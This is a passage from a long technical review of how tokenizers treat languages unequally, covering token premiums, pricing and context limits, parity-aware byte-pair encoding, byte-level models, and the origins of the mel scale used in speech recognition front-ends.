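A few of the figures may reflect the text used more than the language. Vietnamese has a premium of 3.56 under o200k_base but only 1.47 under the tokenizer of Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model. Unicode allows a letter such as ế to be stored either as one character or as a plain "e" followed by two separate marks. If the Vietnamese Declaration uses separate marks, and Qwen's tokenizer joins them before tokenizing, that would account for most of the difference. A Vietnamese user whose keyboard produces the joined characters would then pay much less than the 3.56 premium implies.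 For Yoruba, Câmara cites another audit that used Python programming lessons and found a premium of 2.37, well below the Declaration's 3.14. The lessons probably contain a lot of English and code, which take the same number of tokens whatever language the lesson is in.

Câmara's most surprising result is that Tucano's Portuguese vocabulary gave a lower premium than any of the other six tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of the Global South. The premium fell from 2.11 to 1.61 for Guarani and from 1.59 to 1.21 for Quechua. Câmara suggests that spelling conventions shared with Portuguese explain part of this.

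The English count could explain another part. Tucano's premium for Portuguese is 0.64, so it needs over one and a half times as many tokens for the English Declaration as for the Portuguese one. If it needs 30 percent more tokens for English than o200k_base does, a premium of 1.61 for Guarani comes to 2.09 times o200k_base's English count, and the saving almost disappears. Comparing the raw token counts would settle this. Until then, Tucano's result is good evidence that a different vocabulary changes which language needs the fewest tokens, but it only weakly supports the claim that Guarani speakers would pay less.

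### Price, context and waiting time

One sentence that CLEAR uses as an example takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 78 in Amharic. To see what this means for a user, take a service that charges $5 per million tokens, accepts up to 200,000 tokens at once and writes 50 tokens a second. (These are round numbers for illustration, and companies usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads.)

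| | English | Malayalam | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 13 | 26 | 78 |
| Price of a million such sentences | $65 | $130 | $390 |
| Sentences that fit in the input | 15,384 | 7,692 | 2,564 |
| Time to write 20 sentences | 5.2 s | 10.4 s | 31.2 s |

The price difference matters most to businesses that buy access in bulk. A person on a flat monthly plan pays the same but may reach a usage limit sooner.

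Few real bills would show the full sixfold difference. A typical request also contains the company's own instructions, perhaps some program code, and the model's intermediate reasoning, and much of this may be in English whatever language the customer uses. If *s* is the share of an English customer's bill that goes on such material, then a customer with premium *P* pays

$$B = s + (1 - s)P$$

times as much. With *s* at 0.7, the Amharic customer pays 2.5 times the English price, and a Swedish customer with a premium of 1.35 pays about 10 percent extra. A firm that translates long Amharic documents has almost no fixed English material, so it pays close to six times as much. Discounts for repeated text change the sum again, as do currency and the customer's price tier.

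A low premium doesn't guarantee a low bill either, because companies' tokens differ in size. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, published in July 2026, reports that a code file came to 681 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer and 1,178 with Anthropic's newest. For English prose, Anthropic's count was about 1.4 times OpenAI's. If the models Silfverström tested use these tokenizers, a Swedish text takes about 1.85 tokens (1.4 × 1.32) on Claude Opus 5.5 for each token of the English version on GPT-6.1, compared with 1.35 for the Swedish text on GPT-6.1. At equal prices per token, Claude Opus 5.5 would cost a Swedish customer over a third more, despite having the lowest Swedish premium. That low premium may come partly from splitting English into smaller pieces.

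The limit on input is harder to notice than the price. IT之家 reports that Pratyush Choudhury, co-founder of the Indian investment fund Activate AI, gives the example of a tutor, who has to remember a student's mistakes and the explanations the student has already heard. If each lesson adds 500 sentences like CLEAR's, the service in the table can hold 30 lessons in English, 15 in Malayalam and five in Amharic. After that, the software must drop or summarise the earliest ones. Students taught in Malayalam or Amharic reach that point sooner and have no way of knowing that the language is the reason.

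Delay comes mainly from the answer, because a model can process all the tokens of a question together but writes its answer one token at a time. Users won't mind the delay for a short reply. It may not affect a spoken answer either, because 20 such sentences take over a minute to say aloud, and the model can write them faster than that even in Amharic. But someone who needs all 20 sentences before using the text waits half a minute in Amharic, compared with about five seconds in English.

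### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost?

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of African languages, states that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost and time of training. If that were right, a language with a premium of 6 would cost 36 times as much to train on, which would be a strong commercial reason to leave it out.

Most language models are *transformers*, stacks of similar layers. In each layer, only *attention*, which compares every token with the others, requires computation that grows with the square of the number of tokens. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

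The proportions are easy to estimate. Let *n* be the number of tokens in a passage and *d* the width of the model, which is how many numbers it uses to represent a token. A standard layer holds about 12*d*² adjustable numbers, and each one requires a multiplication and an addition for every token, or 24*nd*² operations in all. Comparing every pair of tokens takes about 2*n*²*d* operations, and combining the results takes as many again. The cost of a layer is therefore roughly

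$$C(n) = 24nd^2 + 4n^2d.$$

With *r* = *n*/6*d*, the ratio of the attention term to the other term, doubling the tokens multiplies the cost by

$$\frac{C(2n)}{C(n)} = \frac{2 + 4r}{1 + r}.$$

For a model 4,096 numbers wide and a passage of 1,000 tokens, the factor is 2.08. It reaches 3 at about 25,000 tokens and 3.6 at 100,000, and approaches 4 only for much longer passages. Many current models also limit how many earlier tokens some of their layers use, which keeps the factor lower.

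Doubling the number of tokens usually only doubles the cost of training. Developers normally pack their training text into blocks of a fixed length. If Amharic text takes twice as many tokens, it fills twice as many blocks, and each block takes the same amount of computation as before. The cost would quadruple if the developer also doubled the size of the model, since training work is roughly the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens. Developers often enlarge a model when they have more text, but here they have the same text split into more tokens. Lundin and colleagues also cite experiments by Ali and colleagues (2024) on European languages, in which the choice of tokenizer increased training costs by up to 68 percent, a serious increase but far less than a quadrupling.

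So a premium of 6 makes a language about six times as expensive to train on per page, and each block holds less of the surrounding page. The quadratic part matters to users when they submit very long documents. The model also stores some numbers for every token it has read, so a long Amharic conversation takes up about six times as much of the chip's memory as the English version and leaves room for fewer other customers.

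Energy use should follow roughly the same pattern. For each token it writes, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and multiply them, whether the token is a whole English word or a third of an Amharic character. The energy for an answer therefore grows about in proportion to its tokens, and somewhat faster in long conversations, where attention has to process more text. Câmara proposes judging models by correct answers per joule, measured at the wall socket. On that measure, a model equally accurate in English and Amharic would score about six times worse in Amharic.

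### Longer languages and real costs

A sceptic can fairly reply that the same text differs in length between languages anyway. German instructions often take up more of a leaflet than English ones, and people don't usually see this as bias.

Text length explains very little of the token premiums for the Nordic languages. Silfverström's Swedish and Norwegian translations were within 0.2 percent of the English in character count. The Danish was 3 percent longer and the Finnish 6 percent, but the Finnish premiums ran from 56 to 100 percent. Viking, an open model from 2024 with a vocabulary built for Nordic text, needed only about 5 percent more tokens for Swedish than for English. As with Tucano, that gap could be small partly because the English count is higher, but the similar character counts don't depend on any tokenizer.

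Chinese is a better test, because each character holds so much meaning that comparing character counts would be pointless. The Chinese version of the Declaration takes 1.70 times as many tokens as the English under cl100k_base, but 0.84 times as many under DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer. English needs more tokens in the second case because a developer with Chinese customers built a different vocabulary.

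The sceptic has a point about perfect equality. In the experiments by Arnett and colleagues, some of the token premium remained even when no language had to share vocabulary space with English, and reducing it took larger vocabularies for some languages than for others. A developer therefore has to choose between treating every language identically and giving every language the same token count.

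The stronger defence of the companies is that a price per token follows their costs. Each token uses computing time, so an Amharic customer who pays six times as much has also caused about six times as much work, and by that standard isn't being overcharged. But the extra work results from a vocabulary the company chose or adopted from someone else, and a different vocabulary would have lowered the cost.

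A company could also keep its tokenizer and charge the same price for the same content in any language. Suppose 90 percent of the content is in English and the rest takes twice as many tokens. The average cost is then 1.1 times the English cost, so English customers would pay 10 percent more and the others 45 percent less. Whether that is fair depends on who should pay for a shared system, as it does when a stamp costs the same for any address in the country. This remedy would cost a company little if most of its customers used English, and much more if its business was mainly in Amharic.

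Changing prices wouldn't make the Amharic answer arrive sooner or let the tutor remember a sixth lesson. Those problems will remain until someone changes the tokenizer. Choudhury accepts that complete equality between languages may be unrealistic, but asks companies to justify large differences that persist and plan to reduce them. OpenAI removed most of the excess tokens for Hindi with one new version of its tokenizer, which makes a premium of nearly 7 for Amharic harder to attribute to the language itself.

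## Whether changing the tokenizer improves a model's answers

Making token counts more equal across languages makes a service cheaper for people whose languages had long encodings, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model's answers in those languages. Models score lower in languages that need many tokens per word. But when researchers changed only the tokenizer, more equal counts left accuracy about the same or slightly lower, and giving extra vocabulary to languages with little text sometimes made a model worse at them.

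### Fertility and accuracy

Lundin and colleagues tested eleven models on AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to international law, in 16 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English. For each of the ten models whose fertility (tokens per word) they could calculate, the team fitted a line for each subject relating fertility to accuracy across the languages. In all 50 lines, accuracy fell as fertility rose. Twelve were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and in those, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

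In a March 2026 abstract, Lundin and colleagues wrote that fertility "reliably predicts" accuracy. In their revised text, they claim only an association and point out that languages with little training text tend to have high fertility. Developers often train the tokenizer and the model on similar mixes of text, so a language that is scarce in both will have high fertility and low accuracy even if high fertility doesn't reduce accuracy.

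Accuracy differed considerably between two of the tested models even though their fertility was the same. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3 and kept the tokenizer. V3 averaged 54.0 percent in the African languages, while R1, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 67.1 percent. The gap to English shrank from 34.4 points to 22.9.

*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) tried to control for the amount of training text when comparing seven models' scores in eleven languages on MMLU-ProX, a difficult multilingual exam. The best predictor of scores was the share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 5.7 more points, or 4.3 after Chiu controlled for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a stand-in for training text. Fertility was a weaker predictor, and its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after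 the same control. Srivastava (2026) found much the same on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, where differences in the amount of text available in each language largely explained the link between fertility and scores.

Chiu also compared five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes that share one tokenizer and training mix. A tenfold increase in size raised the English score by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8, and languages with more whole words generally gained more. The tokenizer didn't vary in this comparison, though Chiu calls it a controlled experiment. Qwen's training mix probably also contains far more English than Hindi, which could produce the same pattern. Chiu accepts that a causal claim would need the actual mix, for which Wikipedia is only a rough proxy.

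Even a better stand-in might not settle the matter. If the amount of text almost determines fertility, few pairs of languages will have equal text and different fertility, so a real effect of the tokenizer could go undetected. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that many gaps between languages shrink when researchers equalise segmentation, encoding and exposure to text. That is a good reason to doubt that some languages are inherently hard to model, but to find out how much a new tokenizer would help, someone has to train the same model with different tokenizers.

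### Helping the worst-compressed language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding gives most of its early merges to the dominant language. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how the program picks each merge:

1. Tokenize a small set of sentences, translated into every language, with the merges made so far.
2. Find the language that needs the most tokens for them.
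3. In that language's part of the training text, find the most frequent pair of neighbours.
4. Add the joined pair to the vocabulary, and join it wherever it occurs, in any language.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop when the vocabulary is full.

Write CR(ℓ; **m**) for the number of sentences per token in language ℓ after the list of merges **m**. The loop is then a step-by-step approximation to

$$\max_{|\mathbf{m}|=K}\;\min_{\ell}\; \mathrm{CR}(\ell;\mathbf{m}),$$

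the list of *K* merges that does best for whichever language it serves worst. Once the vocabulary is built, the tokenizer works exactly as an ordinary one does.

Suppose the two words in the earlier corpus, with 90 copies of "water" and 10 of पानी, are translations of each other. Hindi starts with 12 tokens and English with 5, so Hindi gets the first merge. It still has more tokens than English after each of the next two merges.

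| Merge | Pair joined | Tokens in "water" | Tokens in पानी |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 5 | 12 |
| 1 | e0 + a4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | a Hindi pair | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | a Hindi pair | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | a Hindi pair | 5 | 6 |

Ordinary byte-pair encoding used all four merges on "water" and left the two words at 1 and 12 tokens. The new rule leaves them nearly equal, at 5 and 6 tokens, but increases the corpus's token count from 210 (90 × 1 + 10 × 12) to 510 (90 × 5 + 10 × 6).

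The loss is so large because each English merge given up would have saved about 90 tokens. In a real vocabulary, the early merges save most of the tokens, and the last ones join pairs so rare that few sentences contain them. A developer with 100,000 entries can therefore give up many of the late English merges with little increase in the token count. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic figure. The researchers built both kinds of tokenizer with 90,000 entries and applied them to 100 million sentences, about 90 percent of them English. The total rose from 72 billion tokens to 82 billion, or 14 percent.

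Foroutan and colleagues report a negligible effect on overall compression, but they measured it on parallel text, where every language has the same sentences and so counts equally. If each of the two words above counts once, the new rule uses 11 tokens for the pair instead of 13. A company whose customers mostly write English should expect a figure closer to the 14 percent.

Parity-aware merging can't undo a bad splitting rule. Under GPT-2's rule, पानी still can't be merged into fewer than four tokens, and the algorithm could keep selecting Hindi after there is nothing left to merge. Foroutan and colleagues therefore offer a version that limits how often one language can be selected. With 30 languages, the limit is about seven of the last 100 merges.

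### Equal counts, similar scores

On 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the parity-aware rule lowered the Gini coefficient of the languages' token counts from 0.064 to 0.007, which is the paper's headline reduction of 89 percent. But Foroutan and colleagues trained their language models with two hybrids instead, which make the first half of their merges by the ordinary rule. Hybrids of this kind had coefficients of 0.015 and 0.019 in the same comparison.

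The models had 3 billion parameters and were tested on 12 multilingual benchmarks in 22 languages. Average accuracy was higher with the simpler hybrid than with ordinary byte-pair encoding in 14 languages and lower in six, but most differences were within the margin of error. Foroutan and colleagues treat this as a check for damage, and it is reasonable evidence that the hybrid did no large damage. The tests could hardly have detected an improvement, because in several languages the models did little better than guessing. In Bengali, all of them scored slightly below the 25 percent that guessing would give.

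Lee and colleagues compared four methods in eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including English and Chinese, with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. One method, MYTE, replaces the UTF-8 codes with shorter codes for *morphemes*, the meaningful parts of words. Another, the Byte Latent Transformer, has no fixed vocabulary and groups bytes as it processes text. The table gives average token premiums, hours of training on the same hardware, and test results. For the Byte Latent Transformer, the premiums count groups of bytes instead of tokens. Results for the first three tests are in percent correct, with the score for guessing in brackets. Translation results are in BLEU points, which measure overlap with a human translation.

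| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (33) | 40.6 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Cause and effect (50) | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| Story endings (50) | 57.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| Translation from English | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
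| Translation into English | 12.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

Parity-aware merging removed two thirds of the excess tokens, but the model using it scored slightly lower than the ordinary model in every row of results. Lee and colleagues still recommend it as the default for the region, mainly for the savings to users. That seems a fair reason even without better answers.

MYTE had the best translations and the best score on one of the three multiple-choice tests, but did no better than guessing at story endings. It split the text into 269 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as ordinary byte-pair encoding, so its model used far more computation on the same sentences. The extra computation probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the team reached the same conclusions when it gave every model the same number of tokens. Shorter tokens that match the parts of words may themselves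 help with translation, but few companies would accept the extra computing time.

All four models had little training text in the languages that most needed help. Only 9,998 of the 100 million training sentences were in Lao, and a model could not be expected to learn the language from so few, however they were tokenized.

### More vocabulary, worse predictions

In the largest experiment of this kind so far, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers (*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026). The models in the main comparison had 1.27 billion parameters and differed only in the tokenizer. The team judged them mainly by how well they predicted text in 31 languages, because models of this size score near chance on several question-answering tests.

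The measure was *bits per byte*. If a text of *B* bytes is split into tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. A model that gives a ten-byte word a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs ten bits for it, or one bit per byte, whether the word is one token or five. This makes the measure suitable for comparing tokenizers.

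Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text worsened predictions in all 31 languages, most of all in Chinese, where the measure of prediction error rose by 0.264. Including the small languages barely worsened predictions in the large ones. Extending the tokenizer's text from six languages to all 31 improved predictions in 30 of them, and predictions in English changed by less than the usual variation between training runs.

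After finding that some text helps, the team tried giving the small languages more. It built five tokenizers that gave 30 languages equal shares of text and compared each with a version whose shares were proportional to the amount of text available. In all five pairs, equal shares worsened the average for the 15 languages that had the least tokenizer text under proportional shares. A more extreme tokenizer gave the largest shares to the languages with the least text in the model's training mix. Tamil received the most and had the worst result of any language. Its figure rose by 0.267, about as much as the figure for Chinese worsened when Chinese was left out altogether.

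Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little text to learn the new entries. If a language contributes a million tokens to training and has 2,000 vocabulary entries, each entry occurs 500 times on average. With 20,000 entries, the same text comes to fewer tokens, so each entry occurs fewer than 50 times on average, and the model has few examples from which to learn its meaning. Repeating the text doesn't seem to help. The main models were trained on the same text two or three times, and when the team used enough text to avoid repetition, Tamil's loss fell by about half, to 0.14.

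The same caution applies to parity-aware merging, which also moves vocabulary to languages with little text, though by aiming for equal token counts rather than by changing the shares. The 54 tokenizers included parity-aware ones, but the one with the best average over the 31 languages was an ordinary byte-pair tokenizer built on a mix that covered all of them. It was also among the best eleven for each of the ten languages with the least text. The team recommends starting with proportional shares and testing whether any change in favour of small languages helps.

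The link between fertility and accuracy may exist mainly because compact tokenizers let a model train on more text for the same money. Developers often stop training after a fixed number of tokens, and a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gets through more text by then. *TokSuite* trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenizers, and 100 billion tokens came to 100 gigabytes of text when each byte was a token and 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. Meister and colleagues found that tokenizers with better compression gave better predictions, but when they adjusted for the amount of text in four different ways, the effect was significant in only one. A developer could get the benefit of more text with a less compact tokenizer too, by paying for more training.

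### Merging across spaces

Most tokenizers merge only within words. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) first runs byte-pair encoding within words as usual, then lets the remaining merges cross spaces. Building up words first prevents the vocabulary from filling with fragments that join the end of one word to the start of the next.

One tokenizer with 200,000 entries needed up to a third fewer tokens than an ordinary one to encode the same text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 4 points higher on average over 30 tests than one trained with ordinary byte-pair encoding at the same model size, vocabulary size and training computation. This is the clearest case of a new tokenizer improving a model's answers, but the tests were in English, so it provides little evidence about gaps between languages.

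Arnett and colleagues found that merging across spaces narrows the gaps in token counts. *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025) applies the method to Indian languages, along with splitting rules suited to each language, and reports lower fertility and faster output than earlier tokenizers. Faster output is useful, but it isn't by itself evidence that answers are more accurate.

### Writing words as they sound

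Hindi, Russian and English share many words, such as "doctor", but write them in three scripts, so a tokenizer has to learn each one three times. In *Phonemes to the Rescue*, Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026) converted all text to the International Phonetic Alphabet before tokenizing it. This alphabet has about 200 characters, most of them one or two bytes long, and gives similar-sounding words similar spellings in every language.

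Researchers trained 32 pairs of tokenizers for 18 languages, with one tokenizer in each pair trained on ordinary text and the other on its phonetic transcription, and tested them on 24 languages. The phonetic tokenizers split words into fewer pieces, especially in non-Latin scripts, and worked better on languages and scripts they hadn't been trained on. The number of tokens they produced per byte of input also varied less between languages. This measure differs from the token premium, so users' bills in different languages wouldn't necessarily become more equal. Small models trained on phonetic text did about as well on two language-understanding tests as models trained on ordinary text.

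Phonetic text discards information that spelling preserves. "Sea" and "see" are written the same way, so a model has to tell them apart from context. The conversion software also applies rules for each language, and the version used here couldn't convert *kanji*, the Chinese characters that appear in nearly all Japanese writing. So the team trained and tested on Japanese written only in its two syllabic scripts.

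A phonetic tokenizer also has a reference population. Some English speakers pronounce the r at the end of "water" and others don't, so a transcription has to follow one group or the other. Whoever writes the conversion rules has to pick an accent for each language, and a user who spells words as they sound in another accent may get a different and rarer string of tokens.

### Reading bytes directly

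If the vocabulary is the problem, a model could do without one and read bytes. Treating every byte as a token makes texts very long, so newer designs group bytes into *patches* and run the largest part of the model only once per patch. In the Byte Latent Transformer, by Pagnoni and colleagues (2025), a small model reads the text beforehand and estimates how hard each byte is to predict. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts Qwen models to Kazakh, gives the formula. The uncertainty about byte *i* is its entropy,

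$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<i}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the byte has the value *v*, given the bytes before it. A new patch begins wherever *H* exceeds a fixed threshold. A small encoder then turns each patch into a single input for the main transformer, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

After "wat", a model trained on plenty of English gives "e" a high probability, so "water" will probably stay in one patch. In पानी, the first two bytes of each character are easy to predict, but the third determines which letter it is. If the small model was trained on little Hindi, its predictions will be uncertain at every character, and it will start a new patch there. The threshold is the same for all languages, but the small model predicts some languages better than others.

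This is probably why the Byte Latent Transformer had the highest premium in the Southeast Asian comparison. Its premium averaged 3.38 for scripts with attached vowel signs, such as Thai and Burmese, and 2.36 even for languages in Latin script. Lee and colleagues suggest that the small model was trained on too little text in most languages, and that the design may suit larger collections of text better. According to their summary of the original work, the design matched Meta's Llama 3 with about half the computation per answer. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) describes a successor designed to be faster, which wouldn't in itself make the patches more equal.

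H-Net, by Hwang and colleagues, learns where to split text as the whole model trains, without a separate small model, by comparing its internal representations of neighbouring bytes. Another design, Bolmo, starts from a trained model with an ordinary tokenizer and retrains it to read and write bytes. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, examined a version of Qwen converted this way. In each of 18 languages that Qwen's tokenizer splits heavily, the converted model kept at least 97 percent of the tokenizer's boundaries, because its developers had trained it to imitate them.

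UTF-8 favors some scripts over others even when a model learns its own boundaries, both in how many bytes it uses per character and in how it orders them. After a Hindi consonant, the next character may be a vowel sign, which belongs to the same written unit, or another consonant, which starts a new one. The vowel sign ि is stored as e0 a4 bf and the consonant म as e0 a4 ae. A program that reads only one more byte before deciding whether to cut gets e0 in both cases, so training can't make it decide correctly every time.

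Kim compared encodings using small programs that predicted the boundaries of written units in 17 languages, mostly of South and Southeast Asia. With UTF-8 and one byte of lookahead, the error rate was 8.76 percent. With Kim and Jung's two-byte encoding, which puts the more informative byte first, it was 0.06 percent. Reversing those two bytes raised it to 8.62 percent, so the improvement came from the byte order, not the shorter length. Letting the programs look further ahead also resolves the ambiguity about boundaries. Kim didn't train complete language models with the new encoding, so it is still unknown whether clearer boundaries lead to better answers.

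### Rare words in English

Tokenizers can also serve some English speakers worse than others. Some people use pronouns such as "xe" and "xem" instead of "he" or "she". Ovalle and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters*, found that byte-pair encoding keeps common pronouns whole but splits many rare ones, and that this contributes to models' errors in using them. They tried giving each rare pronoun its own token, and also drawing on what the model had already learned about how common pronouns work. These methods raised accuracy on the rare pronouns from 14.1 percent to 58.4 percent, and outperformed further training with the ordinary tokenizer.

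So extra examples alone don't explain the gain, though the figure doesn't separate the effect of the new tokens from that of the change in training method. Tamil did worse with more vocabulary, probably because each new entry got fewer examples. Ovalle and colleagues added a handful of tokens and trained the model on text full of them, whereas the Tamil model had only a small amount of text for all its new entries. If that is right, a new token helps when the developer also supplies enough text to learn it from.

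Later work on English has focused more on misspellings and other everyday variation than on pronouns. *TokSuite* tested its 14 models on simple questions that most of them could answer, and then on versions altered by native speakers. Relative to the original questions, English spelling and grammar mistakes lowered accuracy by 4 percent for the model that read single bytes and by 18 percent for the one that used a Mistral model's tokenizer. A misspelling changes only a few bytes, but it can break the word into entirely different tokens. People who are dyslexic or writing in a second language would presumably notice the difference most.

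Fertility didn't predict which models would lose the least accuracy when the questions were changed. The model using TokenMonster had the smallest average loss across all the changes, 17 percent, even though TokenMonster has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English, and the test also covered Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The *TokSuite* team thinks it did well because TokenMonster tends to give a word the same tokens wherever it appears, while many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front. But the model also answered fewer of the unchanged questions correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

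Larger models didn't solve the problem. With one tokenizer, the average loss was 26 percent at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22 percent at 7 billion. The general-knowledge part of the test is built on only 40 questions in each language, so small differences between tokenizers mean little, but a gap as wide as 4 versus 18 percent is worth checking before a developer adopts somebody else's tokenizer.

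## How speech is turned into features for recognition

Engineers space the frequency bands of a speech front-end using the mel scale, which comes from listening experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. In April 2026, two researchers in Abu Dhabi reported that a recogniser using these bands made far more errors in languages such as Vietnamese and Thai than in European ones, and that using other bands reduced the difference. Their results for individual languages are fairly good evidence that the front-end matters, but there is much weaker support for their explanation that mel bands are too wide to capture tones.

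### From a sound wave to mel bands

A typical front-end follows the same steps as Whisper's, from 25-millisecond slices to the logarithms of mel bands. At 16,000 measurements per second, each slice holds 400 measurements, and the front-end calculates the slice's power from 0 to 8,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in steps of 40 Hz. The mel bands, called *filters*, overlap. Each filter gives full weight to the frequency at its centre and less to those on either side, and the weight falls to zero at the centres of the neighbouring filters.

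With 40 filters and a new slice every 10 milliseconds, a second of sound becomes 4,000 numbers instead of 16,000. The front-end discards the exact shape of the wave and much of the detail inside each band. This is partly an advantage for English, because "water" is the same word in a high voice and a low one, and wide filters blur the speaker's pitch while keeping the broad pattern that distinguishes vowels.

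In a *tonal language*, pitch also distinguishes words. The Mandarin syllable "ma" can mean mother, horse or scold, depending on its tone. A front-end that blurs pitch could therefore reduce recognition accuracy more for Mandarin speakers than for English speakers.

How much it blurs depends on the spacing of the filters. The usual formula for converting a frequency *f* in hertz to mels is

$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right).$$

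The mel formula converts 8,000 Hz to 2,840 mels. Forty filters divide that range into 41 equal steps of 69.3 mels. In hertz, the filter centres nearest 300 Hz are at 252, 312 and 376 Hz, so the filters there are about 61 Hz apart. Near 4,000 Hz they are almost 290 Hz apart.

Current recognisers often use more filters than this. The first versions of Whisper have 80, and its large-v3 version has 128. The same formula gives these distances between centres (Whisper's own variant of the mel scale puts the low filters slightly further apart):

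| Filters | Spacing near 300 Hz | Spacing near 4,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 Hz | 289 Hz |
| 80 | 31 Hz | 146 Hz |
| 128 | 20 Hz | 92 Hz |

The extra filters help less at low frequencies than the table suggests, because the length of the slice also limits how close two tones can be and still be told apart. The limit is one divided by the length of the slice, which for 25 milliseconds is 1/0.025 = 40 Hz. Two steady tones 40 Hz apart drift apart by one cycle in that time. If they are much closer, the slice ends before they have separated, and no later filter can separate them. In practice the limit is somewhat coarser, because the software fades each slice in and out. With 80 or 128 filters, the slice therefore blurs low frequencies more than the mel scale does.

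### The listeners behind the mel scale

In 1937, the psychologists Stevens, Volkmann and Newman asked five listeners to adjust a tone until it sounded half as high as another. They named their unit the mel, after "melody", and set a tone of 1,000 Hz at 1,000 mels. Their paper gave measurements and a curve but no formula, as Farner (2009) confirmed on a mailing list for hearing researchers. On the same list, Warren (2009) points out that one of the five was a trained musician who couldn't ignore octaves when setting the second tone. Halving a frequency lowers a note by exactly an octave, so the musician could set the tone by recognizing the octave instead of judging how high it sounded.

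Stevens and Volkmann replaced this scale in 1940. They asked listeners to divide the range between a low tone and a high tone into four steps of equal pitch, using ranges of 40 to 1,000 Hz, 200 to 6,500 Hz and 300 to 12,000 Hz. According to Greenwood, who later worked on the mel experiments as a student, speech engineers adopted this second scale. The formula with 700 in it is a later fit to the curve.

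Greenwood (2009) also thinks the mel scale is wrong, and questions using it now "since it appears to be biased". In 1956 Stevens had him and another student test whether the order of the tones mattered, and Greenwood published the comparison in 1997. Seven listeners divided a range of pitch into equal steps, and placed the dividing tones higher when they heard the notes going up than when they heard them going down. Only the rising results matched the 1940 scale, which had no control for order.

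*A harmonious note on pitch* (Elmasian and Birnbaum, 1984) reports another experiment, which found a different scale. Eight people at a Californian university, none of whom considered themselves musicians, judged both the ratio and the difference in pitch between pairs of tones. Their answers fitted a scale on which pitch follows the logarithm of frequency, as on a piano, so a musical fifth is the same size anywhere on the keyboard. On the mel scale, as Stevens himself remarked, the fifth from 2,048 to 3,072 Hz is about seven times as large as the one from 64 to 96 Hz.

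The mel scale was based on a handful of laboratory listeners, and later groups of similar size disagreed with them. The main alternatives based on hearing aren't much better in this respect. The ERB scale (for *equivalent rectangular bandwidth*) estimates the width of the ear's own filters from experiments in which small groups of listeners try to detect tones in noise. The German acoustician Eberhard Zwicker proposed the Bark scale in 1961. Greenwood says that Zwicker's group derived the shape of its curve from other laboratories' data on the smallest differences in pitch that people could hear, then flattened it at the low end for engineers' convenience, and that the curve doesn't follow the group's own measurements. A developer who replaces mel filters with ERB or Bark filters may get a better recogniser, but not one based on a broader range of listeners.

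### Do people elsewhere hear pitch differently?

The best direct test suggests that the mel scale is not specific to Western hearing. In *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*, Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues (2019) tested American musicians and non-musicians, as well as the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon and hear little Western music. Participants heard pairs of tones, often far too high to sing, and sang them back in their own range.

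A person's mental scale for pitch determines what they should sing. Suppose the tones are 800 and 900 Hz, and the singer lowers the first to 160 Hz. If the scale is logarithmic, the singer should keep the 9 to 8 ratio and sing the second at 180 Hz. If it is the mel scale, they should keep the distance in mels and sing 217 Hz. The logarithmic scale fitted all three groups better than the mel, Bark or ERB scale. The result held in a control experiment in which Jacoby and colleagues varied the range of intervals to check that people weren't just stretching what they heard to fit a comfortable singing range.

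The mel scale therefore fails for both Americans and the Tsimane', at least as a scale of melody. Culture did affect how people matched octaves. Americans, especially musicians, tended to sing notes a whole number of octaves from the ones they had heard, but the Tsimane' did not. Both groups were less accurate at very high frequencies, even though the highest notes on Tsimane' instruments are well below those on Western ones.

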